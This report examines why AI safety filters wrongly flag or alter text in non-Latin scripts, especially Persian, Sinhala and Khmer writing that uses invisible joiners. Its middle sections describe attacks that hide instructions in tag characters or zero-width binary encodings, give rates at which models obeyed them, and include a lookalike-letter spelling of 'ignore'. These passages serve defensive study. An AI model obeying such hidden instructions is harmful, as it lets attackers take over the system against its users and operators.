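# Why AI safety filters wrongly block text in non-Latin scripts, and how script-aware filters could be built and tested

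## What are these filters, and what counts as a false-positive burden?

AI safety filters are programs that inspect text entering or leaving an AI product and pass it on, alter it or block it. Companies use them on chatbots, comment sections and software agents to catch abuse, requests for dangerous help, and hidden instructions that would take over the system. Every filter also flags some harmless text. These mistakes are called false positives, and their effect on the writer ranges from a few deleted characters to a closed account.

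These filters are built mostly from English data. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that even recent multilingual filters rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. People who write in Arabic, Devanagari, Thai or Burmese script may therefore encounter false positives more often than people who write in English. It is hard to tell how much more often, because the published figures come from different kinds of filter, use different test sentences and often group languages in ways that hide the cause.

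### Four filters that a message may meet

A message to a chatbot may first pass through an invisible-character check, a rule that flags, strips or blocks text containing characters with no visible shape. The rule addresses a real threat. Unicode, the universal character standard, includes invisible "tag characters", originally meant to label the language of a text, and AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes them as a way to slip instructions into an AI system. Protect AI's *Invisible Text*, the manual page for one such check, includes a few lines of code that make a visible sentence invisible by adding a fixed number to each letter's code. The check deletes four whole classes of character, which cover much more than tag characters. One class includes the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ), which Persian writers need to keep certain letters apart, so the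 check can turn a correctly spelled Persian sentence into a misspelled one.

A toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive or hateful a text is, may come next. It has trouble with harmless sentences that share words with abuse in any language, including English. HateCheck, a public set of English test cases for hate-speech detection, includes a group of harmless sentences built around reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." HateCheck's developers tested four models on that group, and each labelled most of the sentences hateful, according to Sabadin and colleagues.

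A guard model runs before or after a chatbot and labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It mainly targets requests that the chatbot should not fulfil, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes an early design of the company's guard model that gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a near-certain unsafe score. The developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger.

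Then the chatbot opens a web page, and an injection detector searches the page for text that would redirect the system. An ordinary recipe might say "Ignore the instructions on the packet and soak the rice overnight", which looks a lot like an attack. Some detectors use fixed rules instead of a learned model. PromptShield, a small tool of this kind, rates zero-width characters as a high-severity threat, so a Persian web page could be flagged for the same reason as the Persian message. Some products may use only some of these four filters or run them in a different order.

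The weather sentence and the sentence about queer rights are false positives for different reasons, and *HaloGuard 1.0* names the two types. A boundary false positive is a harmless text that shares a topic or vocabulary with something the filter should block. A baseline false positive is everyday text with no such resemblance. Researchers mostly test filters on boundary cases because those are harder, so the resulting false-positive rates are probably well above those in ordinary conversation.

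### Script, language and resource level

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. Scripts do not correspond one to one with languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) explains that Latin and Arabic each serve hundreds of languages or more, Turkish moved from Arabic letters to Latin ones, and Japanese uses four scripts together. A rule that treats mixed scripts as suspicious would have trouble with ordinary Japanese. Many people also write Hindi online in Latin letters (romanised text). The script can affect a filter's results more than the language does. Sabadin and colleagues ran a list of offensive words over Hindi test sentences in Latin letters, and it matched nothing because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari.

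A language's resource level is separate from its script. It refers to how much digital text the language has and how much of that text has human labels such as "hateful" or "harmless". Russian has a non-Latin script and plenty of text, while Yoruba has a Latin script and comparatively little. A shortage affects even the tools that developers use to build filters. Astroware AI's team used a language model to check whether translations of harmful prompts kept their meaning. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review confirmed as accurate.

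Published tables tend to mix these properties. The language groups in *HaloGuard 1.0* include "Arabic-script", which is based on script; "Indic", which covers eight languages in several scripts; and "Low-resource African", which is based on resource level and continent. Its Southeast Asian group combines Thai and Burmese with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Tagalog and Malay, which all use Latin letters, so a high false-positive rate for that group is weak evidence about non-Latin script. A developer who blamed the script would repair the character handling, when the problem might be a shortage of labelled Indonesian text.

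### Code points and categories

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point, which is written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and ZWNJ is U+200C. Each of the standard's 1,114,112 possible code points also has exactly one General Category, a two-letter code for its main use. Programmers can select a whole category with a single expression, which makes categories tempting to use in a filter.

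| Category | Name | What it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo | Other letter | Letters without upper and lower case, syllables, ideographs | Arabic, Devanagari and Thai letters |
| Mn, Mc | Marks | Signs that attach to a letter | Devanagari vowel signs |
| Cf | Format | Invisible characters that affect their neighbours | ZWNJ, tag characters |
| Cc | Control | Codes from older standards | Tab, line feed |
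| Co | Private use | Characters whose meaning users agree among themselves | A company's own symbols |
| Cn | Unassigned | Code points with no character | Places free for future letters |

Protect AI's check removes four classes of characters (Cf, Cc, Co and Cn), of which Cf matters most to ordinary writing. The Unicode Consortium describes these format characters as invisible but able to change how the letters around them join, where a line may break or in which direction text runs. Besides ZWNJ, they include the zero-width joiner (ZWJ, U+200D), which is used to request a join, and the zero-width space (ZWSP, U+200B), which the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* says is for languages without visible word spacing, such as Thai and Khmer. The tag characters also belong to Cf, so a rule that deletes the whole category removes both the characters used in the attack and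 those needed for correct spelling.

A filter that deletes unassigned code points (category Cn) can erase letters from a recently encoded script. Unicode adds characters over time, and a program with an old copy of its tables will class new letters as unassigned. The Unicode Consortium therefore asks software to preserve these code points.

The categories record a character's primary use, not its risk, so this is not a flaw in them. The Unicode Consortium itself warns that the General Category is not always the best classification for a given purpose. A filter also cannot rely on a joiner's script value, because ZWNJ and ZWJ have the value "Inherited", meaning that they take their script from the surrounding text. To judge whether a joiner is in its proper place, a check has to look at the neighbouring characters.

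### Two error rates and a threshold

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Here is one day of invented traffic in one language, with a million harmless messages and about a thousand harmful ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10,000 (false positives) | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
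| Harmful | 901 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,001 |

The FPR is 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1%. The FNR is 100 out of 1,001, or about 10%. Each rate uses only its own row, so a surge of harmful messages would not change the FPR.

Many classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the developer picks. Suppose four harmless messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three harmful ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.45 catches all the harmful messages but wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes that false positive but misses the harmful message that scored 0.5. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because one harmless message scores higher than a harmful one, and only a better model could change that.

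The same trade-off occurs in filters without a numerical score. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into their list of offensive terms, the share of harmless English test sentences that it flagged rose from 52.7% to 70.2%, and the share of implicitly hateful sentences that it missed fell from 60.7% to 45.7%. They also tested the smallest Qwen3Guard, a guard model that sorts text into "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". It flagged 40–50% of harmless sentences in ten of eleven languages when only "Unsafe" counted as a flag, and 78–85% when "Controversial" counted as well. An FPR therefore depends on the filter, the threshold and the test set. The harmless sentences in this test set resembled hate speech, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how many false positives a product would produce in its daily traffic.

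The same threshold can also produce different error rates in different languages. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically scored harmless sentences at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of harmless sentences in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and it missed 54.3% of implicit hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Both languages use the Latin script, so a similar gap between English and Hindi would not by itself show that the Devanagari script was the cause.

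A filter can have a low FPR because it flags very little. The word list that matched nothing in romanised Hindi had an FPR of zero there, the best result in any of the eleven languages, but it also missed every hateful sentence in the test. Ranking languages by FPR alone would suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best.

### From a rate to a burden

In a second language with the same traffic and FNR but an FPR of 3%, the filter would wrongly flag 30,000 messages a day, compared with 10,000 in the first. If 0.1% of all traffic is harmful, each language has the 1,001 harmful messages shown in the table above, and the filter catches 901 of them. Wrong flags then make up 92% of all flags in the first language (10,000 of 10,901) and 97% in the second (30,000 of 30,901). Even if the filter caught every harmful message, the shares would be 91% and 97%. They are this high because the base rate,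 the share of traffic that is harmful, is so low that even a small error rate on harmless text produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

The share of flags that are wrong is a poor measure of unequal treatment. Writers in a language where that share is 97% can lose three times as many messages as writers in one where it is 92%, yet a moderator comparing the two percentages may conclude that the languages fare about the same.

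The ratio of the FPRs is 3, and their difference is 2 percentage points, which here means 20,000 extra false positives a day. Rates of 21% and 23% would produce the same 20,000 extra with a ratio of only 1.1. The ratio measures how much more likely one group is to meet a false positive, while the difference measures how many more harmless messages the filter blocks and is steadier when the English rate is small. For its smaller model, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an FPR of 68.5% in Indic languages and 22.1% in English in the same table, a ratio of 3.1 and a difference of 46 points. Its text also uses an English FPR of 4.3% from a different set of tests, which raises the ratio to 16 and the difference to 64 points. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured refusals by chatbots rather than filters. Harmless prompts met more refusals in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons,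 but English refusals were so rare, at 1.5–2.8%, that the odds ratios were large and imprecise.

The burden of false positives on writers has three parts: the rate, the volume of harmless text exposed to the filter, and the consequence of a flag. The consequence usually depends on the application. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists blocking, a request for clarification, a second opinion from a larger model, a log entry and human review as possible responses to the same signal. A warning delays the writer by a few seconds, while a refusal leaves them without an answer. The harm from silently stripping characters is harder to measure. Protect AI's check returns a cleaned prompt along with its verdict. If an application forwards the cleaned prompt without a notice, the writer's text is damaged but they have no reason to complain, so a count of complaints will miss the harm. There is no agreed way to weigh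 deleted joiners against suspended accounts, which is a good reason to report the three parts separately rather than combine them into one score.

Account penalties need particular care because they are based on accumulated flags. Suppose a product suspends an account after ten flags, and a person sends 600 harmless messages a month. At an FPR of 1%, that person would receive six false flags on average and have about an 8% chance of reaching ten that month. At 3%, the average would be 18 and the chance of suspension over 98%. Tripling the FPR therefore makes suspension about twelve times as likely. This calculation assumes that flags occur at random, but in practice they would probably cluster on people whose ordinary spelling or vocabulary triggers the filter every time.

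## Why does ordinary writing contain invisible characters?

In Unicode text, fonts and layout software determine the shape of most letters from the letters around them. An Arabic letter has up to four shapes, depending on whether it joins its neighbours, and a Bengali consonant may shrink or fuse with the next one. The software usually picks the right shape, but some words need a different one, and the writer then has to put an instruction into the text. The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) and zero-width joiner (ZWJ) are invisible characters that serve as these instructions. Other invisible characters control line breaks, text direction and variant forms of a letter.

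The table gives seven words and phrases with their code points in the order they are stored. The invisible characters are ZWSP (U+200B), ZWNJ (U+200C), ZWJ (U+200D) and the Mongolian vowel separator (U+180E).

| Language | Text | Code points | Without the invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | می‌خواهم ("I want") | U+0645 U+06CC U+200C U+062E U+0648 U+0627 U+0647 U+0645 | میخواهم, a misspelling |
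| Persian | خانه‌ها ("houses") | U+062E U+0627 U+0646 U+0647 U+200C U+0647 U+0627 | خانهها, a misspelling |
| Sinhala | ශ්‍රී ("Sri", as in Sri Lanka) | U+0DC1 U+0DCA U+200D U+0DBB U+0DD3 | ශ්රී, a misspelling |
| Bengali | র‍্যাশ ("rash") | U+09B0 U+200D U+09CD U+09AF U+09BE U+09B6 | র্যাশ, a misspelling |
| Marathi | दर्‍या ("valleys") | U+0926 U+0930 U+094D U+200D U+092F U+093E | दर्या ("sea") |
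| Khmer | ភាសា​ខ្មែរ ("Khmer language") | U+1797 U+17B6 U+179F U+17B6 U+200B U+1781 U+17D2 U+1798 U+17C2 U+179A | Looks the same, but may break badly at the end of a line |
| Mongolian | ᠬᠠᠷ᠎ᠠ ("black") | U+182C U+1820 U+1837 U+180E U+1820 | ᠬᠠᠷᠠ ("look") |

### Persian prefixes and plurals

Persian letters join up within a word, as in handwriting. The verb می‌خواهم begins with the prefix می, which standard spelling separates from the rest of the verb without a full space. ZWNJ does this by giving the prefix's last letter its end-of-word shape, although the word continues. Without ZWNJ, that letter joins the next one, and the prefix is no longer visibly separate. The plural ending in خانه‌ها needs the same separation, and deleting ZWNJ joins two copies of the letter ه. Both deletions produce misspellings rather than different Persian words, and most readers could probably still work out what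 the writer meant.

Besides prefixes and plurals, Merchant, Ramarao and Tang (2025), in *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration*, list auxiliary verbs, the direct-object marker, and compound nouns such as the word for "bookseller" as places where ZWNJ occurs. They built a program that converts Persian between the Arabic and Cyrillic scripts, and had to handle ZWNJ because words that contain it in Iran are usually single words in Tajikistan's Cyrillic spelling. According to the Unicode Consortium, the term for ZWNJ in Iran's national character standard is "pseudo space".

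Writers type the character on purpose. On Persian keyboards, they press Ctrl+Shift+2 on Windows or Shift+Space on Linux, according to an entry in the bug tracker of LibreOffice, a free office suite.

Merchant and colleagues often see writers of informal text leave ZWNJ out or type an ordinary space in its place. People can read both versions, but a program that splits text at spaces will treat the version with a space as two words. A filter that flags ZWNJ would therefore tend to affect people who paste in carefully spelled text, such as a news article or a job application. A developer who tested the filter only on casual chat could easily miss the problem.

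### Consonant clusters in Sinhala, Bengali and Marathi

In most South Asian scripts, a consonant letter includes a vowel, usually a short "a". To write two consonants in a row, the writer puts a vowel-cancelling sign, generally called a virama, after the first. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, the two consonants normally fuse into a combined shape, as when the letters for "k" and "ṣ" become क्ष. Adding ZWJ after the virama normally produces a less complete fusion (क्‍ष), while adding ZWNJ prevents the fusion and leaves the virama visible (क्‌ष). All three spell the same sounds, so deleting the ZWJ or ZWNJ here changes only the appearance.

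Sinhala has the opposite default. The Unicode Consortium's *South and Central Asia-II*, the chapter of the standard that covers the script, explains that the Sinhala virama stays visible and the consonants stay apart unless ZWJ accompanies the virama. The word ශ්‍රී, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka", needs ZWJ to reduce its second consonant, "r", to a stroke below the first. Without ZWJ, the "r" appears at full size and the virama is visible. The pronunciation is the same, but Sri Lankans don't spell their country's name that way.

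ZWJ is so much a part of Sinhala spelling that the Unicode Consortium has given official names to three character sequences that contain it, including the one in ශ්‍රී. It can come before or after the virama. The usual order produces a reduced or fused form, while the reverse order makes two full-sized letters touch. Domain name rules normally restrict invisible characters, but the Sinhala rules from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, include "common sequences using ZWJ" (*Reference LGR for script*, 2024). Adding these raised the number of listed sequences from 4 to 112.

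Bengali uses ZWJ to choose between two ways of writing the sequence "r", virama, "y". The "r" can become a hook above the "y", or the "y" can become a tail after the "r". Software draws the hook by default, and a ZWJ immediately after the "r" selects the tail, which is called ya-phalaa in Bengali. Followed by a vowel sign, the tail spells the "a" of English "bat", so it is useful for borrowed words such as "rash".

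The Unicode Consortium contrasts র‍্যাশ ("rash") with রাশ ("a whole lot"), which has no ya-phalaa. Deleting the ZWJ from র‍্যাশ produces র্যাশ, where the hook replaces the tail and suggests a different pronunciation. It doesn't produce রাশ, because the virama and the "y" remain.

Some Bengali text also contains ZWJs that have no visible effect. After consonants other than "r", the ya-phalaa tail appears without a ZWJ, but the Unicode Consortium permits one there so that a keyboard can produce the same sequence every time a person types ya-phalaa. Old documents may also contain ZWJs in the letter ৎ (khanda ta), which was written as "t", virama and ZWJ until version 4.1 of the standard gave it its own code point, U+09CE. A filter may therefore find ZWJs in harmless text that have no effect or that the current encoding no longer needs.

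Deleting invisible characters does the most harm in Marathi. An "r" before another consonant is drawn either as a hook, as in दर्या ("sea"), or as a curved stroke called the eyelash ra, as in दऱ्या ("valleys"). Unicode has two encodings for the eyelash. One uses a separate letter, U+0931, followed by a virama, with no ZWJ. The other uses the ordinary "r" (U+0930), a virama and ZWJ, and the Unicode Consortium keeps it for compatibility with version 2.0 of the standard. The two look the same on screen, so writers can't easily tell which one they typed. If a filter deletes ZWJ, the word for "valleys" changes to the word for "sea" when the keyboard or document uses the second encoding, but stays intact when it uses the first. Braj Bhasha, a language of northern India, also uses ZWJ to distinguish two forms of "r" plus "y" that differ in grammar.

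The Unicode standard allows software to ignore joiners for some purposes, but that doesn't justify deleting them from the text. The Unicode Consortium says that search tools and spell-checkers should normally disregard joiners when they look for matches, and that layout software may ignore a request to join or separate letters. A search tool can disregard a joiner in a comparison without changing the text. Even for comparisons, the Consortium warns against "blind filtering" of joiners in Indic scripts, because it can erase distinctions that matter to users.

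Other uses of joiners in these scripts are optional. Bengali, for example, has an older, fused style and a simpler modern style for some consonant and vowel pairs, such as "gu" and "ru". A writer can request either style with a joiner. The Unicode Consortium notes that the two styles never differ in meaning and that the font usually determines which one appears.

### Word breaks in Khmer

*Khmer Script Resources*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, explains that Khmer writers put spaces between phrases but not between words. They may mark word boundaries with an invisible character, the zero-width space (ZWSP), which lets a program break lines between words. Without it, the program has to find the boundaries with a dictionary or risk splitting a word.

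A bug report to the Qt Project, which maintains a toolkit for building apps, described Qt's failure to recognise ZWSP as a word separator. It asked for a fix so that lines of Khmer would break correctly and users could select whole words. Deleting ZWSP from a message should cause much the same problems with layout and convenience, but leave the sounds and letters intact.

Typing ZWSP is also optional in some programs. SBBIC, a group that works on Khmer typing tools, told users that LibreOffice finds word breaks automatically and that they could add ZWSPs for manual control. Two people can therefore write the same Khmer sentence, one with ZWSPs throughout and one with none. Besides Khmer and Thai, the Unicode Consortium lists Burmese and Japanese as candidates for ZWSP.

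### Arabic and Hebrew mixed with Latin

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, while Latin words inside them run from left to right. Software works out the order from the letters, but a plus sign or a bracket has no fixed direction. In a Hebrew sentence that means "I am learning C++", the plus signs fall between a Latin letter and the end of a right-to-left line, so the standard rules give them the direction of the line, and the reader sees "++C". An invisible left-to-right mark (U+200E) after the plus signs corrects this, because they then have left-to-right characters on both sides.

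Arabic text also sometimes needs an invisible character to display number ranges in the right order. After an Arabic letter, software displays the page range 10-12 with the 10 on the right, where an Arabic reader begins. If the range comes first in the line, the 10 appears on the left, and the range seems to run from 12 to 10. An invisible Arabic letter mark (U+061C) before the range restores the expected order. Deleting the mark removes no visible characters, but a reader may then misread the range.

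Writers need these marks only where the order is ambiguous, so many Arabic and Hebrew sentences probably don't contain them. Unicode also has paired controls, which open and close a stretch of text with a set direction. If one of the pair is lost, the layout can be wrong up to the end of the paragraph. The Unicode Consortium says that cutting and pasting often separates the pairs, so a stray direction control may have been left by accident during editing.

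Biblical Hebrew has a more specialised use for an invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), which keeps vowel signs in order. In the biblical spelling of "Jerusalem", one letter has two vowel signs, and their order matters to scholars. Normalisation, a routine clean-up that converts equivalent encodings into one form, swaps the two signs unless the joiner stands between them. A modern Hebrew chat message would rarely contain this character.

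A few format characters are visible. The Arabic year sign (U+0601), for example, stretches under the digits of a year but belongs to the Unicode format category (Cf), so a rule that deletes the whole category also removes the sign.

### Letter forms in Mongolian and Japanese

A variation selector is an invisible character that follows a letter and selects a particular form of it. Unicode classes variation selectors as marks (category Mn), so a rule will catch them if it targets every character without a visible shape, but not if it targets only format characters.

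The traditional Mongolian script has its own selectors (U+180B to U+180D and U+180F). Mongolian letters change shape depending on their position in a word, and a selector overrides the automatic shape when a word needs a different one. The vowel separator in the table, unlike these selectors, belongs to Cf. It separates the last vowel of a word from the letters before it, and only this gap distinguishes the written Mongolian words for "black" and "look".

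In Japanese, selectors matter mainly for names. Unicode treats most small differences in how a Chinese character is drawn as font differences, and gives all the variants one code point. The names of the city of Katsuragi (葛城) and the Tokyo ward of Katsushika (葛飾) both begin with U+845B, but the lower part of that character is officially drawn differently in each. Families called Tsuji (辻) may write their name with one dot or two. A selector such as U+E0100 or U+E0101 after the character records the intended form in plain text. Without it, the reader sees the font's default form.

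The Unicode Consortium describes such variants as having essentially the same meaning, so by its account only the appearance is lost. A person whose name uses the variant may disagree, particularly if the text is going onto a certificate. Support is incomplete in any case, since a font that lacks the requested form shows the default one, and many people leave the selector out.

Some variant characters have separate code points, for compatibility with older standards, but normalisation replaces them with the common form. Unicode therefore defines 1,002 sequences with variation selectors, one for each of these characters, so that text can keep the distinction after normalisation. A program that normalises text and then deletes the selectors would erase the distinction whichever method the text used.

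### The exception that English speakers notice

English text contains invisible characters too, mostly in emoji. ZWJ joins separate emoji into one, as UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Fundamentals* mentions. For example, the emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman (U+1F469), ZWJ and a laptop (U+1F4BB). Without ZWJ, the woman and laptop appear as two separate emoji. The keycap emoji for the hash sign includes a variation selector, U+FE0F, which specifies the emoji style.

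An English-speaking developer would see this kind of damage in their first test messages and probably fix it, but the fix may be too narrow. A rule that permits ZWJ only between emoji would still delete it from ශ්‍රී.

### How common are they?

There seems to be no published figure for the share of Persian sentences that contain ZWNJ or the share of Khmer web pages that contain ZWSP, nor similar figures for Sinhala joiners, direction marks or Japanese selectors. The closest is a count in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), made for a study of watermarks that hide data in finished text by adding invisible characters or swapping letters for lookalikes. The study used FLORES+, a public collection of the same sentences translated by humans into many languages.

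The Persian part that they used has 1,012 sentences and 1,739 ZWNJs, or about 1.7 per sentence. If the ZWNJs fell at random, about 82% of sentences would contain at least one. They probably cluster in long sentences and in those with many plurals, which would lower the share. Even so, a message of four or five sentences in this style would very likely contain a ZWNJ, so a filter that blocks any text containing one would block most formal Persian. Chat messages should contain fewer, given the informal habits that Merchant and colleagues describe, but no count shows how many fewer.

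Text in 22 of the 40 language varieties in the study already contained some of the invisible characters that Nemecek and colleagues wanted to insert as a watermark. Khmer was the only variety where this interfered much with the watermark. Its existing ZWSPs reduced the recoverable hidden data by about 5%. Khmer translators evidently use ZWSP often enough to matter, although we can't tell from this figure what share of sentences or pages contain it.

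Counts of ZWNJ on web pages may also be too low, because some programs drop zero-width characters when a person copies and pastes text. Nemecek and colleagues count this loss as routine. A Persian sentence that has passed through such a program looks as if its writer never typed ZWNJ, so a low count in web text is weak evidence that writers leave the character out.

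## What do invisible-character checks do to that writing?

A language model receives a message as a sequence of code points, so it can read characters that are invisible on a screen. Invisible-character checks are meant to stop attackers from hiding instructions this way. Most of them check only whether a text contains characters on a list, and that list often includes invisible characters that Persian, Sinhala and Khmer writers use.

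### Can models read hidden text?

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. Graves hid the instructions in two ways. One used one invisible tag character for each letter. The other wrote each letter as eight binary digits, with ZWSP for 0 and ZWNJ for 1, so "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible characters between the first two words of the question.

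With no outside help, the models obeyed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, the rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. Most of the trials also included a hint in the developer's instructions to the model, such as the full decoding rules. Across all trials with hidden text, the Python tool raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 16.9% to 71.2% and GPT-5.2's from 0.1% to 20.6%. Graves points out that an attacker who controls only a web page can't supply such hints. The high figures therefore measure what a model can decode, not how often a real attack would work.

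Other tests found that some older models followed instructions in hidden text much more often. The security company Trend Micro reports that attacks with tag characters succeeded 87.5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about 3% against Mixtral 8x7B. In Protect AI's *Invisible Prompt Test in OpenAI GPT-4*, GPT-4 followed a message written entirely in tag characters, but adding visible text could make the attack fail. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so none of these figures is a good guide to current ones.

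The binary encoding is hard to filter out because it uses ZWSP and ZWNJ, and deleting those characters would damage Khmer and Persian text. GPT-5.2 followed 20.6% of the instructions written in them but only 0.1% of those written in tag characters, so deleting only tag characters would have given it almost no protection in this experiment. Graves advises developers to target the patterns that encodings produce, because stripping every zero-width character would break Indic text and emoji.

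### What the checks delete or flag

Protect AI's check, part of its LLM Guard toolkit, deletes every character in four Unicode categories, then returns the cleaned prompt, a verdict and a risk score. In the company's GPT-4 example, the check marks the prompt made of tag characters as invalid and returns it empty. The documentation gives no minimum number of characters for an invalid verdict. A single ZWNJ is probably enough, since the check would delete it, but the example doesn't test this.

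Protect AI's *Changelog* lists one relevant fix. In April 2024, version 0.3.12 began to allow control characters such as line breaks and tabs, which are as common in English as in any other language. No later entry through version 0.3.16, in May 2025, makes a similar exception for joiners.

AWS's sample code deletes only the tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) and stray surrogates, which are halves of a character in the encoding Java uses. Deleting a tag character between two stray halves can join them into a new tag character, so the Java version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. The code keeps ZWNJ, ZWJ and ZWSP. AWS warns that some flag emoji, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales, may look like plain black flags to the model. The code leaves ordinary spelling intact in every script, but it also lets Graves's binary encoding through.

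AWS also describes a way to block such prompts by defining tag characters as a forbidden topic in its guardrail product. It advises developers to test this option for false positives on their expected traffic.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a defence for software that screens job applications. A detector reports every format character and every word that mixes Latin letters with another alphabet, then combines the findings into a risk score. A separate step cleans every résumé before it reaches the model, deleting all format characters and replacing lookalike letters with Latin ones. A Persian résumé therefore loses its ZWNJs even if the detector rates it as clean.

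Replacing lookalike letters could also damage Russian text. The word опыт ("experience") begins with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". If the cleaning step replaces that letter with the Latin one, the word looks the same on screen but now mixes two scripts, which the detector treats as suspicious.

In the risk score, the most serious finding counts in full, and each further finding of weight *w* adds *w*(1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the score so far. A résumé is "suspicious" from 0.30 and "malicious" from 0.70. Barach doesn't give the weight of a format character, or say whether ten ZWNJs count as ten findings or one. If each counts separately with a weight of 0.2, the first three bring the score to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.35, so the third makes the résumé "suspicious". The eleventh brings the score to 0.72, which makes it "malicious". Formal Persian with 1.7 ZWNJs per sentence would reach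 eleven in six or seven sentences. Under this assumption, the formula only slows the build-up of weak signals to a top score, which Barach designed it to prevent.

Barach reports no false positives, but the test included only 32 clean résumés, all synthetic. With a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, even for similar résumés. Barach also argues that hidden characters and mixed-script words are abnormal in any résumé, which is wrong for Persian. The paper recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

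The deletions may not be necessary. Barach's system also places each résumé inside a marked block, with an instruction to treat everything inside it as data. In the test, the block alone stopped every attack, while the filters alone let 16.7% succeed. However, the test used a simulated model that Barach had programmed to ignore instructions inside the block, so a real model would probably resist fewer attacks.

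Trend Micro tells developers who collect documents for an AI application to filter out any that contain invisible characters. UnicodeFYI's *Invisible Character Detection and Removal* offers a sample function with separate settings for emoji joiners and Persian ZWNJs. By default, it keeps the emoji joiners and deletes the Persian ZWNJs. PromptShield's basic rule is milder and reports ZWSP, ZWNJ, ZWJ and tag characters at low severity.

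### Warnings on code

Programmers had to deal with invisible characters before chatbots became common. In an attack known as Trojan Source, direction controls make code appear in a different order from the one in which it runs. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on files that contain such controls, and said people who use them on purpose can ignore it. In May 2025, GitHub added a warning about hidden Unicode text more generally, partly because AI systems may interpret it. The announcement doesn't list which characters trigger it. Neither warning changes the file, but a reader who sees one on a Persian document has to work out whether the characters belong there.

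Other coding tools can stop the work altogether. Pylint, a checker for Python code, raises an error when quoted text contains a ZWSP (*invalid-character-zero-width-space / E2515*). The programmer has to write `\u200B` instead, which would make a Khmer sentence very hard to read in the source file.

A warning can also spread from one project to others. Helm is a tool for installing software on server clusters, and *ci* (2026), an entry in its issue tracker, describes three ZWSPs in a comment. They had no effect on the program, but they caused Renovate, a tool that updates software components, to warn every project that included Helm's code. The entry proposed an automatic test that would fail on any invisible or dangerous character.

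### Three texts under nine rules

The following table applies these rules to three harmless texts:

- **Persian:** می‌خواهم خانه‌ها را ببینم ("I want to see the houses"), with two ZWNJs.
- **Sinhala:** ශ්‍රී ලංකා ("Sri Lanka"), with one ZWJ.
- **Khmer:** ខ្ញុំ​រៀន​ភាសា​ខ្មែរ ("I study Khmer"), with three ZWSPs.

"Altered" means that the text loses its invisible characters.

| Rule | Persian | Sinhala | Khmer |
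|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's check | Altered or blocked | Altered or blocked | Altered or blocked |
| AWS's sample code | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Barach's cleaning step | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| Trend Micro's advice | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| UnicodeFYI's function, default settings | Altered | Altered, unless the emoji setting keeps every ZWJ | Altered |
| PromptShield's basic rule | Low-severity report | Low-severity report | Low-severity report |
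| GitHub's direction warning | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| GitHub's hidden-text warning | Passes, perhaps with a warning | Passes, perhaps with a warning | Passes, perhaps with a warning |
| Pylint's ZWSP rule | Passes | Passes | Error |

If an application forwards the prompt as cleaned by Protect AI's check, the model receives misspelled Persian, and if it rejects prompts the check marks invalid, the writer gets no answer. The Khmer sentence would pass all nine rules without its optional zero-width spaces.

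### Words that mix two scripts

Barach's mixed-script rule targets words such as "ignоre" spelled with a Cyrillic "о". A person reads the word normally, but a filter that searches for "ignore" misses it. The rule catches the swap because the word contains letters from two scripts.

Ordinary words can also mix scripts. Korean attaches grammatical endings directly to nouns, so a person who worked at Google may write "Google에서" ("at Google"), a Latin name with a Korean ending. A software developer's résumé in Korean could contain dozens of these words, one for each company or programming language. Whether the detector flags them depends on which alphabets it covers. A version limited to Greek and Cyrillic would ignore the Korean word but still flag the protein name "TGFβ" in an English-speaking biologist's résumé.

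The result also depends on how the software divides text into words. Russian job titles often combine a Latin abbreviation with a Russian noun, as in "PR-менеджер" ("PR manager"). A program that treats the title as one word detects mixed scripts, while one that splits words at hyphens checks a Latin word and a Cyrillic word separately and finds both harmless.

### What users reported and developers changed

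The code editor Visual Studio Code has the best-documented history of repairs. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) introduced highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and characters that resemble ASCII, the set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. In folders the user hadn't marked as trusted, the editor highlighted all non-ASCII characters.

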